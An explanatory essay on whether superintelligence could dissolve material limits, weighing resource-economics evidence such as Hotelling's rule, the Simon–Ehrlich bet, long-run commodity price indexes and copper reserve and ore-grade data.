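# Does resource economics support the idea that superintelligence dissolves material limits?

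## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Resource economics studies how people find, price and use up natural resources such as metals, fuels, timber, farmland and water. Its oldest question is whether an economy can keep growing in a finite world. Miners tend to dig the richest ore first and farmers plough the best land first, so each further tonne of copper or wheat takes more effort than the last, unless someone finds a better way to get it. Krautkraemer (2005), in *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity*, described this as a race between diminishing returns and technological progress.

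So far, technology has mostly overcome resource scarcity. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that food could not keep up with population, and William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that the rising cost of coal would undermine the British economy. Neither foresaw the technological progress that followed. For commodities such as metals and fuels, Krautkraemer found that technology had largely offset scarcity, adding that the predictions of doom had not come true, "at least not yet".

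Some people who expect AI to overtake humans extrapolate from this record. They reason that knowledge overcame scarcity in the past and that AI will produce far more knowledge than people ever did, so raw materials and energy will become effectively unlimited. This reasoning combines several claims of very different strength, and some could be true while others are false.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically all cognitive work, such as research, engineering and planning. The term refers only to cognitive ability, so a superintelligence might design a better copper smelter in an afternoon, but people or machines would still have to build it.

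A takeoff is the period in which AI progress, and perhaps economic growth, speeds up sharply because AI does the work of improving AI and production. Whether economic growth also speeds up matters for material limits, because a boom in data centres, power plants and factories needs far more ore than better software does.

### Three versions of the claim

The weak version of the claim is that more intelligence lowers the cost of materials. Its best-known defender is the economist Julian Simon, who once bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that metals would get cheaper. Simon wrote about people rather than machines, and in *The Ultimate Resource 2* (1996) he argued that the ultimate resource is the human imagination. He described the mechanism in a draft chapter of that book, *Population Growth, Natural Resources, and Future Generations* (1994). More people with higher incomes want more copper, so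 the price rises. The higher price draws in inventors and entrepreneurs, most of whom fail. A few find new deposits, cheaper methods or substitutes, and the price ends up lower than it was before the rise. Simon concluded that the main constraint on having unlimited materials at acceptable prices is knowledge, and that "the source of knowledge is the human mind". Anyone who thinks machines can have minds of the relevant kind can extend the argument to AI.

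Simon went well beyond the weak version. He called natural resources "not finite in any meaningful economic sense" in a line from his book that the economics blog Cafe Hayek reprinted in *Quotation of the Day…* (2011). The claim depends mostly on the word "economic". In *Resources and Population*, a 1996 piece for physicists, Simon measured a resource's scarcity by its price. By that definition, copper can become less scarce every decade even if the number of copper atoms in the Earth is fixed.

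The middle version of the claim is that materials will not slow an AI takeoff. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, considers what happens once automated factories and robots can build more of themselves. On whether resource constraints would be a bottleneck, Forethought wrote that "our guess is that they won't be", because efficiency, substitution and better mining got around such bottlenecks before, but it also called for more research. In a Forethought interview, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Damon Binder, a physicist by training, similarly discusses why scarce raw materials are not "a hard barrier". Forethought expects access to matter and energy to slow the growth of robots eventually, at least until they can expand beyond Earth, but guesses that a fast takeoff could happen before then.

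The strong version of the claim is that material limits no longer matter. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came close to it in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), where he wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". He lists energy as a separate requirement, so intelligence is sufficient only if it can also deliver the energy. Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) sets no such conditions. It says that "growth is infinite" and that better technology and new ideas can remedy shortages of resources. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, was still promising an "age of abundance" from superintelligence and humanoid robots at a White House event in September 2026, according to Hilotin's *Elon Musk* (2026).

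Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, holds a more careful position near the strong end. In an essay for Roots of Progress, he granted that infinite growth on a finite planet is impossible but called growth "practically if not literally infinite" from where we stand, because so much room remains. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries almost ten thousand times the energy people now use, and by his figures deposits of copper, iron and several other metals come to almost a hundred times annual use or more. Crawford was arguing against the pessimists of the 1970s and was not forecasting a takeoff.

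Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, rejects the strong version but accepts much of the weak one. Pueyo's *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018) presents a thought experiment in which superintelligence arrives in an economy of lightly governed firms competing to grow. Very advanced technology could reduce many shortages to a shortage of energy, because with enough energy one can recover even metals scattered in the environment. But energy use gives off heat, and enough of it would warm the planet. Pueyo therefore expected limits to loosen right after superintelligence appears, but added that "this bonus could be exhausted soon" if growth accelerates. Efficiency might not help much, since firms trying to grow would use the savings to produce more.

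Pueyo also allowed that GDP might keep rising through things like online services after the use of matter and energy had stopped growing. The strong version therefore contains two claims, that there is no limit on the value of output and that there is no limit on the tonnes of material used, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### How much copper is there?

People who disagree about scarcity are often counting different things. Copper has at least three totals.

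Reserves are the part of a mineral that geologists have found and that miners can extract at a profit with today's technology and prices. Discoveries, better processes and higher prices raise the figure, while mining and price slumps lower it. Resources, in the geological sense, are reserves plus known or inferred deposits that might become worth extracting. Crustal abundance is the total amount of an element in the Earth's crust, most of it far too dilute to mine today. Mining companies don't plan around this total, but it is the only one of the three that is close to what people usually mean by a finite planet.

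Confusing the totals has produced some bad forecasts. In 1924 the geologist Ira Joralemon predicted that the world's copper would last "hardly a score of years". Crawford explained in the Roots of Progress essay that forecasters often mistake proven reserves for the whole supply, although reserves grow when people have a reason to look for more. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake of counting all the copper in the crust while ignoring what it would cost to extract.

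Much of that cost depends on ore grade, the share of the mined rock that is the wanted metal. Copper ore contained at least 12% copper in the 18th century and less than 1% by the end of the 20th, according to Roots of Progress. At 12%, a tonne of copper takes a little over 8 tonnes of ore, even if nothing is wasted; at 1%, it takes 100. Since 1900, the rock needed per unit of copper has risen about sixteenfold. Crawford estimated that extraction efficiency has also risen roughly sixteenfold, which is why the price has stayed mostly flat. This is decent support for the weak version, but a century of new knowledge kept the price of copper roughly level rather than lowering it.

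All three totals are stocks, which limit how much copper people can ever have, while the yearly flow limits how much they can have this year. A country could have a thousand years' worth of copper and still run short of wire next spring. The flow depends on how many mines, mills and smelters are running, on their power and water supply, and on how much copper is recovered from scrap.

Growth connects the two limits, because a stock runs out sooner when use grows. A stock of a hundred times present annual use, roughly the low end of Crawford's range, lasts a century at constant use. If use doubles every year, it runs out during the seventh year, because 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 is more than 100. Discoveries and recycling would make it last longer, and nobody has shown that copper use would double so fast. Still, a stock of that size is reassuring at ordinary growth rates and much less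 so in a takeoff.

### The argument from history

Advocates rarely set the historical argument out in full. It has five premises, and each needs its own evidence.

1. People repeatedly overcame scarcity. Long records of real prices (prices corrected for general inflation) and of output would test this, provided they include the resources that did run out.

2. Knowledge is what overcame it. The test is to split past falls in cost into the part that came from better methods and the part that came from other things, such as more machinery, cheaper energy or newly opened land.

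3. Lack of intelligence is what delayed that knowledge. Case histories could show how long each solution waited for an idea, and how long it waited for money, experiments, equipment, permission or a high enough price.

4. Much room for improvement remains. Here the evidence is the gap between current practice and the least energy and material that physics allows for the same job.

5. The improvement can come as fast as demand grows. The fastest expansions of mining, refining and power supply on record, compared with the growth that people expect in a takeoff, would test it.

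The weak version can hold with modest forms of the first four assumptions. If a lack of intelligence was one of several causes of delay, more intelligence should still lower costs somewhat. The middle version also depends on the fifth assumption, and the strong version depends on a form of the fourth in which the room never runs out.

The record supporting the first premise is good but shorter than it sounds. In an essay for Roots of Progress, Crawford recounted that the US Geological Survey expected in 1909 that American oil output would reach zero around 1935, but output hit an all-time high in 2024. In the same essay, Crawford places Malthus at the end of an era in which land did constrain growth. Simon likewise dated the fall in real food and material prices to the last 200 years, so scarcity held for most of history. The record also covers only some of what nature supplies. Krautkraemer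 separated commodities from what he called resource amenities, such as clean air, a stable climate and working ecosystems, and concluded that these amenities had become scarcer. Most of them have no market price, so people don't get the price signal that, in Simon's account, prompts them to look for a solution.

The AI argument depends most on the third premise, which gets the least attention of the five. Simon gave it some support. In *Population Growth, Natural Resources, and Future Generations*, he argued that engineers paid to solve a general enough problem will solve it about as predictably as a dairy turns milk into cheese. More engineers, human or artificial, should then mean more solutions. But in the same chapter he claimed that libraries already held the technology to feed, clothe and power a growing population for seven billion years, and he thought sound law, politics and markets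 might matter more in the long run. If he was even partly right, a good share of the remaining scarcity has causes that better engineering would not remove.

Simon's optimism also depends on demand growing slowly. He granted that supply has little chance of adjusting to a sudden jump in demand, but argued that industry has "plenty of time to respond" because population grows slowly and children use few resources for years. A takeoff would remove that time. Krautkraemer, citing an earlier study, reported that the output of American extractive industries rose about sixfold between 1870 and 1958. That is roughly 2% a year, or a doubling every 34 years. Forethought tentatively estimated that self-building robots could at first double in number in about a year. The two rates are not directly comparable, because not every robot needs a matching amount of new ore, but the gap is wide enough that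 the American record cannot settle the fifth premise.

Defenders of the middle version can reply that the robots raising demand can also meet it. Altman imagined humanoid robots running the whole supply chain, from digging and refining minerals to driving the trucks. In that case, mining's slow growth in the past is weak evidence of the fastest rate possible, because it partly reflects slow growth in demand and in the number of workers and machines. The disagreement is then about whether mines, smelters and power plants can multiply as quickly as the factories that depend on them.

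## What commodity prices show about scarcity

The claim that people have repeatedly overcome scarcity rests mostly on price data. Tonnes of reserves are a poor measure of scarcity because the figure changes with technology, whereas a price reflects geology, technology, wages and demand together. In *The Scarcity of Resource Economics*, Norgaard (1986) accepted this as a good reason to prefer prices and costs to tonnes, but argued that prices and costs cannot measure scarcity either.

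### Hotelling's rule

As Krautkraemer explained, the price of an extracted resource has two parts:

P = C + R

Here C is the cost of extracting one more tonne, and R is the resource rent, the part of the price above C, which goes to the resource's owner. The rent exists because a tonne sold today cannot be sold later. If copper in the ground were unlimited, competing owners would undercut one another until the price fell to the extraction cost, leaving no rent.

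In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out how the rent on an exhaustible resource should change over time. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and a mine owner can earn a rent of $10 on a tonne today. If the owner sells the tonne and banks the rent, it grows to $10.50 by next year. An owner who expects next year's rent to be lower than that will sell now, and if many owners do so, today's price falls and less remains for next year. An owner who expects a higher rent will wait. Owners stop shifting their sales only when they expect the rent to rise at exactly the rate of interest, r:

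R in year t = R today × (1 + r)^t

Now suppose the tonne sells for $100, of which $90 is extraction cost and $10 is rent.

| Year | Rent | Price if extraction cost stays at $90 | Price if extraction cost falls 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $100 | $100 |
| 20 | $27 | $117 | $87 |
| 50 | $115 | $205 | $147 |
| 100 | $1,315 | $1,405 | $1,327 |

If the extraction cost is constant, the price rises slowly at first and then rapidly. If mining methods improve, the price falls for about 19 years, then rises as the growing rent outweighs the savings. A falling price therefore does not rule out depletion, because the price could still rise later.

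In the early 1980s, resource prices seemed to have entered the rising half of the U-shaped curve. The economist Margaret Slade reported in 1982 that the prices of copper, iron, nickel, silver, tin, coal and natural gas had been rising for much of the period since 1945. Most mineral prices then fell, which Krautkraemer attributed to substitution, new reserves, and methods that used less material or handled poorer ore.

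Rents themselves are hard to observe, since owners seldom sell unmined ore on its own. Hotelling's rule implies that rents should rise over time, but most studies that tried to measure them found that they had fallen, according to Krautkraemer. An important exception was the timber value of standing Douglas fir between 1940 and 1970. Schwerhoff and Stuermer (2015), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth*, called the mismatch an open question. They proposed that firms keep inventing ways to mine poorer rock, so the stock that matters to owners is not fixed. Low rents are consistent with this explanation, but also with the possibility that owners misjudged how much there was.

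### A century of extraction costs

The economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse avoided the problem of measuring rents by looking at production costs. In *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), they calculated how much labour and capital American farms, mines, forests and fisheries used per unit of output from 1870 to 1957. If depletion had outweighed technical progress, each unit should have required more labour and capital over time.

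Most sectors came to need much less labour and capital per unit of output. With 1929 set at 100, the amount needed per unit of minerals fell from 211 to 47, while the country's use of minerals rose about fortyfold. In farming, it halved from 132 to 66. Forestry was the exception, with the labour needed per unit of sawlogs rising from 59 to 90.

Costs were falling outside the resource industries too, from 136 to 68, so Barnett and Morse also checked whether extraction costs had fallen only because of progress elsewhere. Farming costs had fallen about as fast as costs in the rest of the economy, and mining costs had fallen much faster. This is about as good as evidence gets for the premise that people overcame scarcity, at least in one large country with a lot of unexplored land.

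The calculation is weaker evidence about how farms and mines saved work, because it left out energy, and miners had replaced some of their labour with fuel. Krautkraemer reported that the output of American mining per unit of energy rose from 1919 to the mid-1950s and then fell to half its peak. Some of the saving in work therefore came from using more energy, so it doesn't support the idea that intelligence alone can overcome material limits. The figures also missed the labour and capital used to produce what farms and mines bought from other firms, such as fertiliser and contract services. Norgaard thought that these purchases accounted for much of the rise in productivity.

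Luck in exploration also played a part. People can dig the best deposits first only if they know where they are. Norgaard quoted a 1944 study of American oil and gas in which producers kept moving to new fields that yielded more per well than the old ones. Costs fell there partly because the better fields were found later. A superintelligence might be very good at finding rich fields, but each one can be discovered only once.

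### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The best-known test of the optimists' case is Simon's bet with Ehrlich. In 1980 Simon bet that raw materials would not become more expensive, and let Ehrlich choose the materials and the period. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose ten years and five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), they put $200 on each metal, and the loser would pay the percentage change in its inflation-adjusted price. For example, Ehrlich would owe Simon $48 if copper fell by 24%, and Simon would owe him the same amount if it rose by 24%. The prices of all five metals fell, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07 in October 1990.

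Because a single decade proves little, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, simulated the bet from every possible starting year. Using US Geological Survey prices from 1900 to 2008, adjusted for consumer price inflation, they simulated buying equal dollar amounts of each metal every year and checked the basket's value ten years later. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 12.8%, and 59.5% of the 25-year bets. The decade of the actual bet was among the 15 worst for him.

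The results from other ten-year windows are a good reason not to treat the bet as proof, but they support Ehrlich less than they seem to. The windows overlap heavily, so 109 years contain only about ten independent decades. The average gain is also biased upward. If a metal doubles in price and then halves, it ends at its starting price, yet the two bets on it return plus 100% and minus 50%, an average of plus 25%. The data also end in 2008, after a steep climb in metal prices.

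Our World in Data counted each metal separately by calendar decade and found that each man would have won about half the time. Hannah Ritchie, who wrote the analysis, thought ten years was too short to test either man's view, since both views concerned the long run. Since 1900, the five prices have risen and fallen a great deal but ended up not far from where they started, while the world's yearly output of copper has grown about 40-fold and nickel about 250-fold. Ritchie sided with Simon on that basis. The record supports his view that metals are not running out, but not his bolder prediction that prices end up lower than before each rise.

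### Two long price records

Two much broader records seem to show different trends. In a 2019 revision of their paper, Schwerhoff and Stuermer built an equally weighted index of inflation-adjusted prices for 65 non-renewable resources from 1700 to 2018, and found no long-run trend. They also tested each resource separately, and for most of them could not reject the hypothesis of zero price growth. Over the same three centuries, yearly extraction rose more than 6,000-fold, from about 3.3 million tonnes to 21 billion, while world economic output rose about 190-fold.

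Jacks (2017), in *From Boom to Bust*, found a modest rise in commodity prices instead. The study follows 40 commodities, including crops and livestock as well as minerals and fuels, and most of the price series start in 1850. Its main index weights each commodity by the value of world production in 1975. In Jacks's 2024 update, which covers 42 commodities up to 2023, that index stands 41% above its 1900 level, 47% above 1950 and 16% above 1975. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, used Jacks's data, by then extended to 2024, to check on the bet. The index of all 42 commodities was lower in 2024 than in 1980, although copper and chromium prices were higher.

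Most of the disagreement comes from how the indexes weight their components, especially oil. In an index with 65 equally weighted components, doubling the oil price adds about 1.5%. In Jacks's index, petroleum has a weight of 24%, so the same doubling adds about 24%. Schwerhoff and Stuermer themselves found that oil and gas were the resources whose prices had risen markedly since the 1970s.

The best choice of weights depends on the question. Jacks rejected equal weights because they make rye, with about $5.6 billion of production in 2011, as important as petroleum, with about $3.2 trillion. Jacks chose weights from 1975 as a compromise, because weights from 2011 would favour whatever had become most expensive by then. Equal weights are better for judging whether a typical mineral is running short. Weights by value are more useful for estimating the cost of supplying a whole economy, and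 so for a takeoff, though an economy full of robots might spend its money on different materials than the world did in 1975.

The start date also affects the measured trend. Jacks's index has risen by 0.53% a year since 1950 but only 0.28% a year since 1900. Most of the commodities that the two records don't share are crops, and these don't explain why the records differ. Crops have mostly become cheaper, so leaving them out would make Jacks's index rise faster.

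Jacks's estimate that prices have risen 47% since 1950 is a small enough trend to be sensitive to the deflator, the measure of general inflation used to adjust the prices. Jacks used American consumer prices and got similar results with three other measures. But consumer price indices probably overstate inflation, because they give too little credit for improvements in the quality of goods. A tonne of copper has not improved, so adjusting its price with such an index makes it look cheaper than it is. If the overstatement were half a percentage point a year, the 47% rise would be about 112%.

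The "flat" and "rising" records are closer than they sound. A rise of 0.3% a year adds up to 35% over a century, while most of the short booms that Jacks identified raised prices by 25% to 75%. A trend that slight is hard to detect in such noisy prices, so a study could fail to find it even if it exists. On either record, prices rose far less than in the Hotelling table, but they also did not fall towards zero, as they would if materials were becoming effectively unlimited.

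### Crops, metals and fuels

The averages combine two groups whose prices have moved differently: commodities that people grow or raise, and commodities in the ground. Jacks considered this split underappreciated. Grains and "soft" commodities such as cotton, coffee and sugar have become cheaper for more than a century, while petroleum, natural gas and precious metals have become more expensive since 1900. Among other metals and minerals, aluminium, iron ore and lead fell in price, while copper, nickel and potash have risen since 1950. Excluding energy, the upward trend for commodities in the ground is much weaker. Beef and lamb are exceptions in the first group, as both became more expensive.

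This split explains much of the older optimism. In an earlier, much-cited study, Paul Cashin and John McDermott found that real commodity prices had fallen by about 1% a year, but Jacks pointed out that their index included only metals and soft commodities, with no energy.

Crops got cheaper because yields rose. Krautkraemer reported that American maize yields hardly changed between 1800 and 1930, grew by about half by 1950, and then tripled by 1984. By 1995 maize, rice, soybeans and wheat cost roughly half what they had in 1960. A study of commodity markets quoted by Conversable Economist (2023) gives a similar account, in which the Green Revolution pushed food prices down while metal prices cycled around "a quite flat trend".

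Brian Potter, who writes about construction and manufacturing, has suggested in a passage reprinted by (Roughly) Daily that a commodity tends to get cheaper the more its production resembles manufacturing. By this he means a repetitive process that people can steadily improve and a supply that does not run down. Industrial diamonds are the extreme case, with a price that fell by 99.9% between 1900 and 2021 as manufacturers learned to make them. If Potter is right, the history is more encouraging for materials that an AI-run economy could make in a factory than for those it would have to dig up, and the same goes for energy.

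Jacks found 91 complete cycles in which a commodity's price rose at least 20% above its trend and then returned to it. These cycles tend to start when a region industrialises and its demand exceeds what existing mines, wells and smelters can supply. The high price then prompts exploration and new technology, as Simon described, but most cycles took 10 to 20 years to reach their peak. An AI building boom that lasted only a few years could end before prices came back down, unless machines made the supply response much faster.

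China's industrialisation is the most recent large example. Prices climbed from the late 1990s and peaked around 2010. Even then, Kirchner noted, the index of 42 commodities was lower than in 1980, although chromium, copper and nickel were higher. Starting from 1980 makes this comparison look more favourable, because prices were then near the top of an earlier cycle. The same starting year helped Simon win his bet.

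### Prices in hours of work

Some optimists prefer to measure prices against wages. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy did this in a reply to Kiel and colleagues, published by Human Progress, a project that collects data on improvements in living standards. They divided the price of each metal by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers to get a "time price", the hours someone must work to buy the metal. By this measure, Simon wins 54.2% of 110 ten-year windows from 1900 to 2019. The original contract had a war clause, and if one drops the years in which the United States was at war, he wins 69.9% of the remaining 73 windows.

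The change over the whole period is much larger. The dollar price of the five-metal basket rose by 2,909%, but wages rose by 23,485%, so the time price fell by 87%. The amount of work that bought one basket in 1900 buys almost eight today.

This is real progress for workers, and it is evidence against the fear that growing scarcity would make people poorer. But it is little evidence about metals themselves. Metal prices after inflation are close to their 1900 level, so nearly all of the 87% comes from wages rising faster than prices in general. The hours of work needed to buy anything with a constant real price would have fallen by about as much. Pooley and Tupy's measure shows that the economy as a whole got much better at turning labour into goods, and that metals did not prevent this.

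The measure would also give odd results in the future the AI argument is about. If machines did most of the work and human wages fell, buying copper would take more hours of work even if mining it had become cheaper. If wages soared, copper would look abundant even if its real price had doubled.

### Can a price be trusted as a measure of scarcity?

Prices can stay low despite depletion, and they can also rise without it, as in the obvious case of oil. Until 1973 a state agency, the Texas Railroad Commission, largely set the world price, and Jacks gave this as a reason for not using weights from before 1975. After 1973, OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, restricted supply. Because oil makes up so much of the index, part of the index's rise since 1950 may reflect control of the oil supply rather than depletion.

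Cartels have trouble keeping prices high. In figures that Krautkraemer collected, a petroleum price index set at 100 in 1970 reached 320 in 1980, then fell to 117 by 1995 as buyers in North America and Europe cut back and new supply arrived. A cartel can distort prices for a decade or two, but it would need ever more market power to create a trend over a century.

Wars and recessions distort prices over shorter periods. *Commodity Markets Outlook* (Vorisek, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2025) reports that commodity prices rose by about 125% between 2020 and 2022. That is about three times the rise in Jacks's index since 1900, and mineral depletion doesn't explain such a large rise in two years. Oxford Economics expected the Iran war to raise the prices of more than two-thirds of commodities in 2026, according to its *Commodity Prices* page.

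Prices also leave out some costs. A mine that pollutes a river may pay nothing for the damage, and overfishing can keep fish cheap for a while. Krautkraemer cited an estimate that people had over-harvested 75% of fisheries. In a background paper for the World Bank, Slade (1992) argued that such market failures can hold a price below the true cost but cannot make it fall relative to other prices.

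That reply works only if the unpaid part of the cost stays about the same. Suppose a tonne of metal costs $90 to produce and does $10 of damage that the producer doesn't pay for. If a new process lowers the production cost to $80 but raises the damage to $25, the price drops while the full cost rises from $100 to $105. The reply probably holds for minerals since the early 1980s, because prices fell even though, as Krautkraemer observed, producers had begun to pay for some of the environmental damage they caused. It is much less convincing for the climate or wild fish.

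Norgaard's objection would apply even in a market without cartels or pollution. Economists start from the theory that if resources are scarce and their owners know it, prices will rise. They then observe that prices have not risen and conclude that resources are not scarce. But this follows only if the owners know how much there is. If they do, economists could just ask them instead of studying prices. If they don't, price indicators are "as likely to indicate their ignorance as the reality", according to the abstract of Norgaard's *Economic Indicators of Resource Scarcity*. And an economist cannot tell whether the owners know without already knowing whether resources are scarce.

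If every owner of copper believed there was twice as much of it as there really is, they would all accept low rents and sell freely, and the price would stay flat for decades. Economists would report that copper was abundant. The price would jump only when the mines began to run out, too late to serve as a warning.

The objection still has defenders. In an essay for Cato Unbound's *Why Malthus's Gospel of Growth Was, and Still Is, Wrong*, a former student of Norgaard's conceded to Tupy and Pooley that Ehrlich had been wrong about looming shortages, but maintained that prices reflect investors' beliefs more than long-run physical scarcity.

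The objection is much stronger against forecasts than against the historical record, part of which does not depend on what anyone believed about the remaining stock. Beliefs can push the rent down, but the price still has to cover the cost of extraction. Miners came to deliver about 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 at roughly the same price, and they could not have done that for a century if the cost of extraction had climbed far above the price.

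Krautkraemer reported that forecasters of oil supply persistently predicted prices that were too high and output that was too low. If traders shared these views, their errors made oil look scarcer than it was, though future errors could go in the other direction.

Forecasting from prices is even harder than usual for an AI takeoff. Today's copper price reflects what traders believe about AI, and many of them may not have considered factories that build more factories. A stable price is therefore poor evidence that copper would stay cheap in a takeoff, just as a price spike would be poor evidence that it was running out.

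Norgaard wanted economists to keep their price series, but also to work with natural scientists and look directly at the quality of the deposits people were mining and the changes in technology that made those deposits usable.

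## How reserves grow as knowledge improves

Good records make it possible to study copper deposits and technology directly, as Norgaard wanted. In 1995 the world's copper reserves were 325 million tonnes, or 31 years of mining at that year's rate. By 2023 annual mine production had more than doubled, yet reserves had reached about a billion tonnes, or 43 years of mining, according to Philibert and Arndt's *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (2025).

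Copper reserves have averaged 38 years of use since 1960, according to *Long Term Availability of Copper* by the International Copper Study Group (ICSG). Between 2000 and 2022, miners extracted 396 million tonnes, nearly as much as the total reserves reported in 2000, yet reserves doubled to 890 million tonnes. The latest US Geological Survey (USGS) figures, in Flanagan's *Copper* (2026), show that mines produced 23 million tonnes in 2025 and reserves stood at 980 million tonnes, again about 43 years' worth at that rate.

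Oil has a similar record. Between 1997 and 1999 the world extracted an average of 23.7 billion barrels a year, according to *Imperfect Measures* (2001), a draft book chapter on mineral depletion. At that rate, the next 25 years would have used up about 590 billion barrels, and actual output was higher. Yet Schwerhoff and Stuermer, citing a 2017 survey, give reserves of roughly 1,770 billion barrels, or 55 years of output. That is more than all the oil extracted through 2024, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) puts at 1,572 billion barrels.

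### A working inventory

Reserves stay at around a few decades of use because it rarely pays to prove more. Before a company can count a deposit as reserves, it has to drill and test the rock and get a qualified geologist to sign off on the figure. The company pays for this now but might not sell the metal for decades. At 7% interest, $100 of profit thirty years away is worth about $13 today. *Imperfect Measures* therefore describes reserves as "working inventories" and notes that many mining companies have little reason to add to them once they cover 20 to 30 years of production. So having 43 years of copper reserves doesn't mean that copper will run out in 43 years, or that the next additions to reserves will be as easy as the last.

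Philibert and Arndt estimate that copper's price after inflation has roughly doubled since the 1990s. Some of the growth in reserves since 1995 therefore came from higher prices, which made poorer rock worth mining, rather than from better knowledge. The price has risen much less since 1900, so better knowledge is a more plausible explanation for the growth in reserves over that longer period.

New discoveries have recently added little copper. S&P Global's *New major copper discoveries remain scarce; late-stage assets drive growth* (2025) lists only six major finds between 2020 and 2024, which together hold 8.8 million tonnes, less than the world mines in five months. More than 70% of the growth in the copper that S&P Global tracks came from older projects in late stages of development. Discoveries are scarce partly because companies have cut the share of their exploration budgets spent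 on new ground to a record low. AI-guided exploration might find more, but a copper deposit takes about 17 years on average to go from discovery to production.

The reserve figures also depend on how strictly reserves are defined. Flanagan lists 100 million tonnes for Australia but notes in a footnote that 27 million meet the mining industry's stricter reporting code or an equivalent.

### Why poorer ore need not mean dearer metal

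Schwerhoff and Stuermer modeled how reserves could be refilled for centuries without the price rising. Their model combines an assumption about geology with one about technology.

Geochemists usually assume that ore grades follow a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the grade follows a bell curve. Rich deposits are rare and small. Poor ones contain far more metal in total, because there is so much more poor rock. Schwerhoff and Stuermer simplify this to:

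R(O) = δ / O

Here O is the ore grade, R is the quantity of metal at that grade, and δ is a constant that is larger for common elements such as iron than for rare ones such as gold. Halving the grade doubles R.

The second assumption is that research gradually lowers the poorest grade that miners can work, O*:

O* = e^(−μN)

N is the level of extraction technology and μ measures how much each advance helps. Each advance cuts the lowest workable grade by the same proportion, so each cut is smaller in percentage points than the last.

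Suppose each advance halves the workable grade, from 4% to 2%, then to 1%, then to 0.5%. The first advance opens up a band of ore two percentage points wide, the next a band one point wide, and the last a band only half a point wide. But each band is twice as rich in metal per point as the one before, so every advance adds the same tonnage. Adding up all the metal in ore down to O* gives the total that has become reserves, S:

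S = −δ ln O* = δμN

The logarithm from the geology and the exponential from the technology cancel out, and reserves grow in proportion to technology.

In the model, each advance is a new machine that works only on ore of a particular grade. A firm pays 1/η to invent the machine and ψ to build it, and the machine opens up δμ tonnes of metal. Competition pushes the price per tonne down to the cost:

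p = (1/η + ψ) / δμ

None of these terms depends on how much metal people have already mined, so the price stays flat. If demand doubles, firms invent and build twice as many machines. Owners earn no scarcity rent, which fits the low rents most studies have found.

This formula is useful for thinking about AI because it separates the cost of inventing a machine from the cost of building it. Suppose a machine costs $30 million to invent and $70 million to build, and opens up 20,000 tonnes of metal. The metal then costs $5,000 a tonne. If AI made invention free, the metal would still cost $3,500 a tonne. A superintelligence could do better by designing machines that each open up more ore, since doubling μ, the amount each machine opens up, halves the price. AI-run factories might also build the machines more cheaply. But the price in the model is relative to other goods, so cheaper building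 would lower it only if mining machines got cheaper faster than everything else.

A one-time improvement in research lowers a resource's price only once. Something like this may have happened after the First World War, when the real prices of the main industrial metals dropped and then stayed roughly at the new level. *Can ultimate recoverable resources (URRs) be assessed?* (Wellmer, Scholz and Bastian, 2023) connects the drop with cheap bulk mining and with flotation, a process that separates grains of metal-bearing mineral from finely ground waste rock. Demand for metals slumped at the same time, so technology may not explain the whole drop.

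### Not an engine of growth

Schwerhoff and Stuermer conclude that the extraction sector is "not an engine of growth". In most of the economy, people can use an idea over and over. A better electric motor design is as useful in the thousandth factory as in the first. In their model, however, mining technology gets used up along with the ore, because miners need another machine once they have exhausted the deposits that suit the current one. Doubling the spending on research and equipment only doubles the supply of metal, which economists call constant returns to scale.

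If they are right, mining can keep up with an economy that is growing for other reasons, but it cannot make growth accelerate. This gives some support to the middle version of the abundance claim, because poorer ore need not hold the economy back. But materials would not become almost free as intelligence increases, because each extra tonne would still need its share of new equipment, however clever the designer.

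The assumption that each technology works on only one grade of ore is probably too strict. Mines have used flotation for about a century, while ore grades fell several-fold. If methods carry over to poorer ore, adding intelligence would help more than the model implies. But the model leaves out energy use and pollution, which tend to rise as ore gets poorer.

The flat price also depends on the two curves having the right shapes. Schwerhoff and Stuermer acknowledge that the price rises over time if poorer ore holds less extra metal than they assume, and falls if it holds more. So the model explains how flat prices could come about, but it is not separate evidence that they will last.

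The evidence on the technology curve is mixed. Schwerhoff and Stuermer note that copper grades fell more and more slowly between 1800 and 2000, which they take as a sign of diminishing returns. Wellmer and colleagues, using data up to 2018, found that the decline was speeding up. The average grade fell by 0.15 percentage points between 1950 and 1978, and by 0.88 points between 1990 and 2018.

They read the fall in ore grades as a sign of progress. They argue that if miners had turned to poor ore for lack of anything better, the price should have risen. They conclude that miners dig poorer ore because technology lets them, not because demand forces them to. This is convincing for most of the twentieth century, but less so after 2000, when the real price rose. Wellmer and colleagues themselves attribute a sharp drop in grades around 2011 to higher prices.

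### Copper ore from 2% to 0.5%

The average grade of mined copper ore fell from roughly 2% in 1900 to roughly 0.5% today, according to Binder. Ignoring losses, miners must dig, crush and grind 50 tonnes of ore to get a tonne of copper at a 2% grade, and 200 tonnes at 0.5%.

That is a fourfold increase since 1900, much less than Crawford's sixteenfold. Waste rock may explain a good part of the difference. A typical open-pit mine removes about 2.5 tonnes of waste for every tonne of ore (Skinner 1979, *Earth resources*), and underground mines avoid most of this digging.

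Total costs do not rise quite as fast as the tonnage of rock. Mills turn ore of any grade into a concentrate with a fairly standard copper content, often around 30%, so smelting and refining cost about the same whether the ore was rich or poor. Only mining and milling get more expensive, though their costs can rise faster than the tonnage because poor ore often contains smaller mineral grains and mills have to grind it more finely.

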